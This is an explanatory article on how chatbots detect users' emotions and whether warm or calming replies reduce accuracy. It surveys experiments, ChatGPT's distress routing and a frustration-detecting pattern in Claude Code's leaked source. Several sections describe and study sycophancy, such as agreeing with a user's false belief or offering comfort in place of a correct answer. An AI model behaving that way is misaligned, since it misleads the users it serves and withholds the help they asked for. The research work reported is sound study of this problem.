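# How a chatbot's reading of a user's mood changes its answers, and whether calming the user costs accuracy

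## From emotional wording to a changed answer: the chain and its terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write a reply piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text so far. People ask them about homework, symptoms, broken code and family quarrels, often while angry, frightened or sad. Some chatbots respond to such messages differently than to calm ones, by reassuring the user, slowing down, passing the message to another model or suggesting outside help. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran controlled experiments on how this affects the quality of the answer. The experiments test different steps between message and answer, so their results can appear to conflict when they do not.

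Suppose a student writes a Python loop using `range(1, 10)` to print the numbers from 1 to 10, but it stops at 9. The student could simply ask a chatbot why, or could first say that they have been at this for five hours, are about to fail the course and feel like crying. The right answer is the same in both cases. Python's `range` leaves out its upper limit, so the student needs `range(1, 11)`.

The distressed message may get exactly the same reply as the calm one. It may get the same correction after a line of comfort, such as "five hours on one bug is miserable". It may get a worse answer, such as advice to use `range(0, 10)`, which prints 0 to 9 and still misses the 10. Or the reply may suggest a break and reassure the student that everybody struggles with code, without fixing the loop. Many users would welcome the comfort, but one participant quoted in *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset on how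 people perceive empathy in chatbots, said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

### The chain, and a path around it

Four links connect the student's message to the quality of the reply:

emotional cue → inferred emotion → response strategy → task performance

The emotional cue is the wording, or in speech the tone of voice, that expresses a feeling ("feel like crying"). The inferred emotion is the system's estimate of what the user is feeling. A separate classifier may output it as a label, or it may exist only as a pattern in the model's internal activity. The response strategy is the kind of reply the system gives, such as solving the task, reassuring the user, refusing, or pointing to outside help. Task performance is how well the reply does what the user asked, which researchers usually measure as accuracy on questions with known answers.

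A model that has inferred a user's emotion can still respond in different ways. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) lists de-escalating, refusing harmful details and redirecting toward safer alternatives as separate ways to respond once the model has recognized a risk. A model can also be right about the emotion but wrong about what the user wants. The crying student may want sympathy, or may just want the bug fixed. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) treat the model's assumption about what the user wants as a possible cause of sycophancy in its own right. They prompt a model to score, from 0 to 1, how far a user is seeking emotional support, validation, information and so on.

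Emotional words can also change an answer by a direct path, in which the model neither infers a mood nor chooses a strategy. The words are part of the model's input, like the numbers in a sum, and may throw off the calculation. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) describes one form of this, "attention competition", in which emotional language draws the model away from the key numbers. In one of its problems, a man drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour throughout, and the model has to find how far he is from home. He is 3 hours' drive away, or 54 miles. The researchers also rewrote the problem in a disgusted voice, with "nauseating" trips and a "pathetic" speed, and a small model answered 234, the whole distance driven (13 × 18). The direct path is enough to explain this error, but the model might also have represented the disgust internally.

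The closest published match to the chain comes from Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, who study models that take in speech directly. They borrow a scheme from the psychologist Egon Brunswik and measure three things on the same recordings: whether the voice expresses frustration, whether the model labels it frustrated on request, and whether accuracy on the task changes. (Response strategy is not a separate link in their scheme.) Crossing the last two gives four cases, to which they attach these names:

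| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels the user frustrated | genuine robustness | affect-driven drift |
| Model does not | unperceived invariance | unperceived sensitivity |

They count frustration as perceived if it raises the rate of "frustrated" labels by more than 10 percentage points. They count behavior as changed if accuracy moves by more than 5 points and the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. In the left-hand column, where the answer is unchanged, the model may have detected the frustration and carried on with the task, or missed it altogether, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Unperceived sensitivity is roughly what the direct path would look like from outside. The match is only rough because "perceived" here means reported when asked, and a model's internal activity may carry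 information that its report leaves out.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

To test whether emotional wording changes accuracy, a researcher keeps the model fixed and varies the wording of the message. The result combines the effects of every route from cue to answer, including the direct path. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the wording matters, but not that the model classified the user's mood, let alone that an attempt to calm the user caused the drop.

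To test whether a warm style changes accuracy, researchers keep the messages fixed and train or instruct the model to sound warmer. The messages need not contain any emotion, and a model that is warm to everybody has inferred nothing about this particular user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, take this approach and define warmth by how far a model's output leads users to infer positive intent. Because any further training can alter a model in ways unrelated to tone, they also trained comparison models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, instead trained their comparison models on conversations with the replies left in their original tone. The two controls aren't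 interchangeable, because cold replies are also a change of style and could have effects of their own.

Neither of the experiments above can show whether the system's classification of the user causes the change. To test that, a researcher has to alter the inferred emotion while leaving the message alone, for instance by swapping the label that a classifier passes on. Inside a model, the equivalent is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity to test whether its behavior changes. Cheng and colleagues do this with assumptions about what the user is seeking instead of emotions. They locate the directions with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from internal activity. A design that separates all the links in the chain has to combine several of these manipulations.

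### Comfort, calming and agreement

Empathic framing is acknowledgement or comfort around an answer, whether or not the answer itself changes. De-escalation is a response strategy defined by its aim of calming the user. *Quality statement 2* from NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service, describes de-escalation as techniques "aimed at defusing anger and averting aggression". For chatbots, the term must also cover distress. A chatbot can try to calm the student without any comforting words, by giving one small step and asking what the screen shows. It can also open with sympathy out of habit, without trying to calm the student.

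Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose the student adds that `range` surely includes its last number, so the Python installation must be broken. A sycophantic chatbot would agree and explain how to reinstall Python, though its tone might be cold. A chatbot can also be warm without being sycophantic, by saying how maddening the bug is and then telling the student that the installation is fine.

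The literature also uses "sycophancy" more widely. Cheng and colleagues work with "social sycophancy", which includes emotionally validating the user's perspective, hedging, and accepting a flawed premise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists affirming users' feelings among the dimensions that earlier work proposed, and raises the question of whether people see those dimensions as distinct. On the wide definition, a harmless line of comfort can count towards sycophancy, so a finding that empathic replies are more "sycophantic" may be partly true by definition. It therefore helps to check which sense a study uses. Questions with known answers test the narrow sense.

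Comfort can also take the place of an answer, even when the reply endorses nothing false. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) detect this with a "deletion test", in which raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. Without its supportive sentences, the reply that corrects the loop still contains the correction, but the reply about breaks and struggling has almost nothing left.

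### How the experiments measure it

A matched pair is two versions of one task that differ only in the emotional cue. The simplest way to make one is to put an emotional sentence before a question and leave the question's wording unchanged. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with sentences such as "I feel like crying over this mess", which in one case precedes a multiple-choice question about saving for a vacation. The added emotion can seem artificial. Dokme and colleagues instead rewrite the whole problem so that the emotion runs throughout the text. This risks changing the content, so they check that the quantities and relationships stay the same. They also write unemotional paraphrases of similar length, since any rewording might affect the answer.

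Pairs can fail to match in less obvious ways. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) compares neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions. In one neutral version, the user asks whether justice is harsher for people from minorities. In the negative version, the user calls that claim dubious and invites the chatbot to agree. The user's stated opinion changes along with the tone, so a different reply might reflect sycophancy more than a response to emotion.

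For accuracy, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with reference answers. Four of them recur:

- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that take 2 to 8 steps to solve, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MedQA: multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, 12,723 of them in English, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected.
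- TriviaQA: 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*.
- TruthfulQA: 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*.

Studies that use the same benchmark can test models differently. Shi and colleagues score MedQA as multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues turn its exam cases into conversational questions ("My brother, a 15-year-old...") and let the model answer freely. Studies also differ in how they handle non-answers. Under the original TruthfulQA rules, "No comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude refusals from most of their analyses. A reply that comforts the user and asserts nothing false could therefore pass one test, fail another and be excluded from a third.

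A program can check a number or a multiple-choice letter. Free text usually goes to a judge model, a language model that scores other models' replies. Judge models make mistakes, so careful studies compare their scores with human ratings. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and collected human ratings on 470 outputs.

Researchers make a model warmer through either fine-tuning or a system prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Warmth training is fine-tuning on replies that have been reworded to sound warmer. A system prompt is an instruction that the operator places before the conversation, and it does not change the parameters. Shi and colleagues, for example, compare prompts at four levels, from one that asks for direct answers without emotional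 language to one that puts emotional connection first.

Studies report changes in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two can give very different impressions. A rise in the error rate from 4% to 6% is 2 points, or a 50% relative increase. A rise from 40% to 42% is also 2 points, but only a 5% relative increase.

The last tool is the difference of differences, which tests whether warmth costs more accuracy when the user is emotional. The numbers here are invented:

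| | Neutral questions | Emotional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, wrong answers | 10% | 12% |
| Warm model, wrong answers | 16% | 22% |
| Extra errors of the warm model | 6 points | 10 points |

The difference of differences is 10 − 6 = 4 points. Someone who compared only the two extreme cells, 10% and 22%, would see a gap of 12 points and might blame all of it on warmth towards upset users. In fact 2 of those points appear in the original model when the wording turns emotional, and 6 appear in the warm model on neutral questions. Only the remaining 4 belong to the combination. Luo and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to perception:

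I = (p_AV − p_AN) − (p_BV − p_BN)

Here p is the share of recordings that a model labels frustrated. A and B stand for frustrated and neutral wording, and V and N stand for frustrated and neutral voice. I is how much more a frustrated voice raises p when the wording is frustrated than when it is neutral.

The difference of differences depends on the scale used. If warmth doubled the error rate everywhere, from 5% to 10% on neutral questions and from 10% to 20% on emotional ones, the difference of differences would be 5 percentage points even though the relative increase was the same. A positive figure also doesn't show whether the model classified the user's mood. The warm model may have inferred that the user was sad and offered comfort instead of a correction, or its training may have made it easier for emotional words to disrupt its reasoning.

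## How products in use detect a user's mood and what they do with it

Companies have handled users' emotional cues in at least three ways. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a separate detector that could pass a message to a different model. Anthropic gave its programming assistant, Claude Code, a detector that records whether the user seems frustrated but doesn't change the reply. A chatbot can also work without a separate detector, in which case the model that writes the reply has to recognize the mood itself.

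| Arrangement | What it reads | What it decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | the message and its conversation | whether the topic is sensitive | which model answers |
| Recording | the typed message | whether it contains certain words | the company's usage statistics |
| Model alone | the whole conversation | nothing that a log would show | the reply itself |

### Routing in ChatGPT

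In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5, a program that picks which model will answer. It sends simple messages to a fast chat model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that when its system detected "signs of acute distress", the router would also send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and better resisted attempts to talk them out of it.

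By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system on users, and its scope sounded wider. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system may switch models when conversations touch on "sensitive and emotional topics". A user can raise such a topic while calm, for example when writing a poem about a dead grandmother. Turley added that the router decides message by message, that switches from the default model are temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks.

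When the student from the previous section writes that they can't get a loop to print the number 10 and feel like crying, the router classifies the message, in context, as sensitive or not. If it is sensitive, a different model writes the reply. The student's next message ("ok, what does `range(1, 11)` do?") is classified separately and may go back to the usual model. We can't tell whether the first message would trigger a switch because, as Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out, it was not clear how sensitive a topic had to be.

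OpenAI soon changed its router to send messages showing distress to its faster chat model, GPT-5 Instant, if the user was on the automatic setting or on another model without reasoning. According to the October 3, 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had trained GPT-5 Instant to detect and respond to distress more accurately, and the model now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such conversations.

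OpenAI compared the models on conversations about distress, so we can't tell from its results which is more likely to fix the student's loop. Switching models changes everything at once, including knowledge, reasoning and tone, so the answer could get better or worse even if neither model did anything to calm the user. In September 2025 the distressed student might well have got a more careful answer than a calm student would have, because the switch was to a reasoning model.

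### How routing stands now

OpenAI later removed the router for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that, as a result, OpenAI also stopped forwarding distressed messages from free and Go users. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that GPT-5.2 Instant, which now handled all their requests, scored as well as or better than the reasoning models on most safety tests. It said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved.

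For paying users, it is less clear whether distress routing still exists. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with the model to which the router had been sending distressed messages. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) records that automatic switching between the Instant and Thinking modes became a setting on paid plans in March. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users had GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chats and free users had GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI does not mention distress routing in its notes for that month, and its last entry on the subject in its model notes, which run to August 2026, is from October 2025. The separate distress router may still exist for some subscribers under another name, or OpenAI may have dropped it without an announcement. I lean towards the second, given the reason OpenAI gave for the free plans,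 but that is a guess.

OpenAI's more recent work addresses risks that build up slowly, which a router that judges each message can miss. A question about medicine doses, ordinary by itself, is alarming if the same person wrote last week about wanting to die. In May 2026 the company described training ChatGPT to connect such signals within a conversation. It also described a system for connecting them across conversations, in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a programmer who is crying for some other reason shouldn't get a summary.

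This is a hybrid of the arrangements in the table. A separate model detects the user's mood, and the result changes the input to the answering model but not the model itself. An inference about a user can also outlast the chat it came from, so the summaries need to be accurate. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations.

OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. When signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't convert these figures to percentage points. The company also tested whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests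 that the summaries don't make replies less appealing, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unaffected, because people can like two answers equally even when one contains a mistake.

### Recording in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of about 500,000 lines. Developers found, among other things, a regular expression for detecting frustration, which is a pattern that a program compares with text letter by letter, without a language model.

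In *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*, Rakutko reproduced the pattern Claude Code uses to flag negative messages and traced where the result goes. The program converts the user's message to lower case and searches it for a fixed list of words and phrases, such as "wtf", "horrible", "so frustrating" and "this sucks", along with stronger swearing. If it finds one, it sets a field called `is_negative` to true. The program sends the field's value to Anthropic's analytics with facts such as the message's length, but without the user's words. The message itself goes to the Claude model by a separate path.

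The pattern detects mood crudely because it only matches listed phrases. It would flag "find every review that contains the word horrible" even if the user were in a good mood, and it would miss the message from the student who feels like crying, which contains none of those phrases.

The people who read the code surrounding the pattern concluded that its flags don't change how Claude responds. Some commentators suggested that a run of flags might make Claude more empathetic or apologetic, but they were speculating from the fact that the pattern existed. The developer Alex Kim, who wrote one of the first analyses, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), told Scientific American in *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that the signal "doesn't change the model's behavior or responses". Kim thought it measured product health by showing whether frustration rises or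 falls from one release to the next, and noted that a pattern costs nothing to run, while a language model would be expensive at that scale.

Another developer, Rahat Chowdhury, said the same on social media. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that the signal was one of several the team used to judge whether people were having a good experience, and that it went on a dashboard. Tangermann reported both remarks in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*. Cherny didn't explicitly say that the flag had no other use, so Rakutko's tracing of the data is better evidence. But Rakutko traced the data only within the program on the user's computer, which doesn't rule out a later use on Anthropic's servers. None of these sources gives any sign of such a use, and no evidence supported the speculation about a more apologetic Claude.

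The one exception was in the interface. When an Anthropic employee seemed frustrated, Claude Code could ask them to share the session's transcript. Rakutko found that Anthropic had disabled this for everyone else.

The product detected an emotional cue and stored the result, but did not use it in the reply. If Claude apologized to an angry user, the apology would have come from the model responding to the swearing in the message, not from the pattern that detected it. However, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that a company can start using signals it already collects in other parts of a product without users expecting it.

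### The model alone

After OpenAI removed the router for free users, a single model handled their messages. Any emotion it inferred existed only in its internal activity, so neither outsiders nor OpenAI could look up a label for it.

A chatbot learns in training to respond to distress with a certain kind of reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company writes detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and which replies it wants, then trains the model towards those replies. Clinicians wrote ideal responses and rated the model's. In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests a grounding exercise with slow breathing, and asks whether the user could talk to a professional or a trusted friend.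 This reply combines de-escalation with empathic framing and avoids sycophancy.

One weakness of this arrangement is that every new model has to learn the skill again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 model did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. In those tests, 90.1% of its messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the earlier model, although OpenAI saw no such decline in its trials with real users. A separate detector could stay in place when the model changed. But a model that reads the whole conversation has more information than a detector that looks for swear words, and it can answer the question and respond to the mood in the same reply.

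### What outsiders could see

Users noticed the routing before OpenAI explained it in any detail. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user who had chosen the older GPT-4o reported that some replies were labelled as coming from GPT-5, often in the middle of a conversation. The user also said the replies seemed more polished and emotionally flat.

The most detailed outside analysis is *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which examines 48 exchanges and the technical data that ChatGPT sent to the browser. The data included the name of the model that had answered, which was sometimes `gpt-5-chat-safety`, a model OpenAI had not documented. This is good evidence that ChatGPT switched models. Lex also concludes that the router reacts to any emotional or personal language, but the data cannot support that conclusion.

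In one of Lex's comparisons, a plain request to distil the last reply stayed with the chosen model, but a second request for the same thing, which opened with "That's amazing, Nexus", went to the safety model. Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot's persona. The second message added both praise and the persona's name, and it came at a different point in the conversation, so the praise, the name or something in the earlier messages may have triggered the switch. Lex also picked out exchanges in which a switch had occurred and sorted them by apparent intent. That shows which messages were rerouted, but not how often emotional messages trigger a switch compared with unemotional ones.

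Other explanations compete with emotion too:

- **Topic and risk.** Messages about suicide are usually sad, so a detector that looks only for the subject would appear to respond to sadness. The Decoder reported that users had found what looked like a second route, to a different model, for requests that might involve something illegal.
- **Difficulty.** The router also sends hard questions to reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after the launch of GPT-5 that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. A long and anguished message about a legal dispute could be routed for the legal part.
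- **Software updates.** OpenAI changes its models every few weeks, sometimes specifically in tone, as with GPT-5.2 Instant in early 2026. In OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, it warns users that style may shift when it replaces a model. Someone who has a sad conversation on the day of an update may well blame the sadness.

A label is better evidence of a switch between models than a change in style, because it identifies the model. Style has also become weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the August 2026 update brought the tone of the Instant and Thinking modes closer together so that a switch between them would be harder to notice. Neither a label nor a change in style shows why a switch happened. Finding the cause takes repeated trials with matched pairs of messages, sent in random order over a short period.

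### How often a detector is right

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how common the conversations it worries about are:

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. All the figures are estimates from OpenAI's own detection methods, which it expects to revise, and they don't cover ordinary anger or sadness.

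Because distress is rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 0.5% of a hypothetical 1,000,000 messages, or 5,000, come from people in distress. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 4,500 messages correctly and 19,900 by mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From distressed users | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
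| From everyone else | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 24,400 flags, 4,500 (about 18%) are correct. The rest are on messages from people who are not in distress. The detector wrongly flags only 2% of those people's messages, but they send so many that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision, and the share of distressed messages that it catches is its recall. With *b* for the share of messages that come from distressed users, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of other messages that it wrongly flags:

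precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If *b* falls to 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the same invented detector makes 450 correct flags and 19,990 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 2%. In the original example, cutting *f* from 2% to 0.1% would leave only 995 wrong flags and raise precision to 82%. The usual way to lower *f* is to require stronger signs before flagging, but then the detector misses more people who need help. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff in a footnote, where it compares the task to screening for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

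One would expect complaints about harmless messages from such a system, so they don't show whether the detector was made well or badly. Judging that would require the router's precision and recall, which OpenAI has not published.

How much a wrong flag matters depends on how the flag is used. On Anthropic's dashboard it hardly matters, because the team is watching a trend, and a rise in flags is still meaningful if the pattern misfires at about the same rate in every release. With routing, a wrong flag gives a calm user a different model for one reply. If a person has to read each flagged conversation, wrong flags take up time that someone in danger may need. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company sends conversations to human reviewers when users appear to be planning to hurt others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too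 Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that cannot keep up.

Products can also fail to send an alert when they should. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, but received no parental alerts. The detector may have worked and a later step may have stopped the alerts, since trained reviewers are also involved before an alert goes out, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

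### Is routing worth it?

The argument for routing is that the rare case can be very bad. Heise's report mentions lawsuits in the United States over a teenager's suicide, in which ChatGPT is said to have offered help with a suicide note. If one model is less likely than another to do this, it makes sense to use the safer one when there are signs of danger, even weak ones. The invented example has about 4.4 wrong flags for every right one, so routing is worthwhile if the average benefit to a distressed person is more than 4.4 times the average harm to someone switched for no reason. That condition isn't hard to meet when the benefit might be a saved life and the harm is one stiff reply.

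But switching models helps only if the new model handles distress better than the user's usual one. If it doesn't, wrong flags do harm with no benefit to offset it. This was essentially OpenAI's reasoning when it removed the router from its free plans. I find it persuasive if the test scores carry over to real conversations, but that is far from certain, because the company's August 2026 tests and its trials with users disagreed.

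For some users, the harm also goes beyond one stiff reply. Users told The Decoder that harmless romantic language changed the chatbot's behavior, as though normal storytelling were being treated as a risk. Many were paying for access to GPT-4o because they liked its manner. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes their anger at losing the model they had chosen whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. Some asked to be able to switch the router off. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Even a small group can have a fair complaint, though, and these users objected to getting a different product from the one they had selected.

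The lack of notice seems to me the stronger objection. OpenAI had announced in early September that it would route cases of acute distress to a different model, but ChatGPT did not alert users when it switched, and Turley said only that it would name the model if asked. Users who don't know about the switch have no reason to ask. If they get a worse answer, they can't tell whether the question was hard, the model was different or their own wording had triggered a switch. Lex adds that if the official reason for a switch is acute distress, switching a user implicitly labels them a possible crisis case.

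Products can tell users when they switch models, as Anthropic does for a different risk. Its Claude Fable models pass certain requests about hacking and biology to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the reply, and can choose to have the conversation pause instead. Emotion is a more sensitive subject, and a banner saying that the system has found the user distressed could make them feel worse, but a label that only names the model would avoid that.

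## Testing whether the model has registered the user's emotion

A chatbot that fixes the crying student's loop as well as it would a calm student's may have registered the distress or missed it. If it missed the distress, a later version trained to detect emotion better could answer upset users differently, even though the old version seemed unaffected by their mood.

Researchers can ask the model what emotion it detects, or try to read the emotion from its internal activity. Luo and colleagues did both in their November 2026 study of voice models.

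### One question, four recordings

The researchers took 400 questions from four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions. A language model turned each question into a script for reading aloud, then wrote an impatient version. In one script, the user asks for the value of 5⁵ ÷ 5⁴ − 5³ + 5² × 5. In the impatient version, the user asks for the same value but first demands that the assistant "actually read this carefully". Text-to-speech software then read both scripts in the same voice, once calmly and once with irritation. Comparing the four recordings separates the effect of frustrated words from that of a frustrated tone.

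Some questions lost necessary information when they were rewritten. One impatient script referred to the options "A through J as given" but left them out, so a model would have failed however well it handled the speaker's frustration. The researchers discarded 47 questions for faults like this, leaving 353 questions and 1,412 recordings. They played the recordings to eight models. Six were commercial, including two of Google's Gemini models. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio, had open weights, which anyone can download and inspect.

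They also had to check that the irritated voice sounded irritated. Ten people listened to 15-second excerpts, ignored the words as far as they could, and labelled each voice neutral or frustrated. When the wording was neutral, they were right 65.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the irritation was audible but mild. The models got the same excerpts and the same instruction to judge only the tone. This is how often each group chose "frustrated":

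| Wording | Voice | People | Models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 25% | 0–4% |
| Neutral | Frustrated | 56% | 0–2% |
| Frustrated | Neutral | 38% | 42–62% |
| Frustrated | Frustrated | 63% | 48–66% |

People judged frustration mostly by the voice. An irritated voice raised their "frustrated" labels by about 31 points with neutral wording and 25 with frustrated wording, while frustrated wording in a calm voice raised them by only 13. The models relied almost entirely on the words, which they had been told to ignore.

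To check that the models could judge tone and understood the question, the researchers played them clips of actors speaking bland sentences in strong anger. Seven of the eight models labelled 73–100% of these clips frustrated, while the eighth, Muse Spark 1.3, labelled only 21% of them that way. None of the eight labelled a neutral clip frustrated. So most of the models can detect emotion in a voice when it is strong enough, but they did not report the milder frustration that people could hear.

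### Robust, or just unaffected?

The irritated voice had little effect on the models' accuracy. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.7, and for seven models the confidence interval included zero. Those seven did not report the frustration in the voice, so Luo and colleagues classify the result as unperceived invariance. If only the answers had been tested, the seven models would have been classified as robust, even though the result doesn't show how they would respond if they did register the frustration.

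For frustrated wording, accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +2.6 points. Here the models did apply the label, to 40–75% of the full recordings in which a calm voice read impatient words, so the researchers call the result genuine robustness.

The conclusion about the voice is well supported, but the one about wording is weaker. The label came from a separate run in which the prompt asked about tone, while the prompt in the run scored for accuracy said only to answer the task. A model might detect frustration when asked about it but not while solving an equation. Also, when a model labels a calm voice frustrated, its wrong answer about tone shows that the emotional words influenced the label, but the researchers never asked it directly whether the wording was frustrated.

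The accuracy figures also don't rule out real losses. ByteDance's Doubao model lost 3.9 points with frustrated wording, with a confidence interval from a 7.8-point loss to zero. The researchers count it as robust because the loss is below their 5-point threshold. MiMo-Audio answered just 22.5% of the neutral recordings correctly, and 5.3% of the mathematics questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. Muse Spark's score for following instructions fell by 10.1 points with frustrated wording. That may be a real weakness, though one or two of the 32 comparisons of this kind would look significant by chance.

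The researchers also checked whether frustration changed the style of the replies to the instruction-following tasks, by counting words and looking for phrases such as "sorry", "I understand" and "take a breath". Neither the user's wording nor the user's voice detectably changed the style in any model. In these tests, at least, registering frustration did not lead the models to try to calm the user.

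Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was the only model whose accuracy clearly changed with the voice. It scored 7.7 points higher when the voice was irritated, going from wrong to right on 36 questions and from right to wrong on 13. The gain disappeared when the words also expressed frustration. The model almost never labelled the irritated voice as frustrated, so it seems more likely that the voice affected its answers directly than through an inferred mood. The effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but nobody has explained it.

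Only the results on wording are relevant to users who type. The same is true for voice assistants that first convert speech to a transcript, because the transcript leaves out the tone of voice.

### Reading the open models

To look for information that the models' reports left out, Luo and colleagues trained probes on the two open models. At each layer, a model represents what it has processed so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe learns a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, and computes

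score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The researchers trained the probe to give irritated voices higher scores than calm ones, then tested it on questions that it had not seen.

The probe could have cheated by measuring time. Irritated speech was usually faster, and the irritated recording was the shorter of the pair for 234 of the 353 questions. Always picking the shorter one would be right 66% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for the questions where the irritated recording was shorter and those where it was longer, and averaged the two:

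*A* = ½ (*A*_shorter + *A*_longer)

A probe that uses only length gets every pair right in one group and every pair wrong in the other, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, middle layer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last audio stage | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Last layer, where the answer begins | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers for the language model, carries a moderate signal of the user's emotion. That signal weakens on the way to the answer. In MiMo-Audio, the final value is consistent with guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni retains some of the signal, but it labelled none of the 353 irritated recordings as frustrated.

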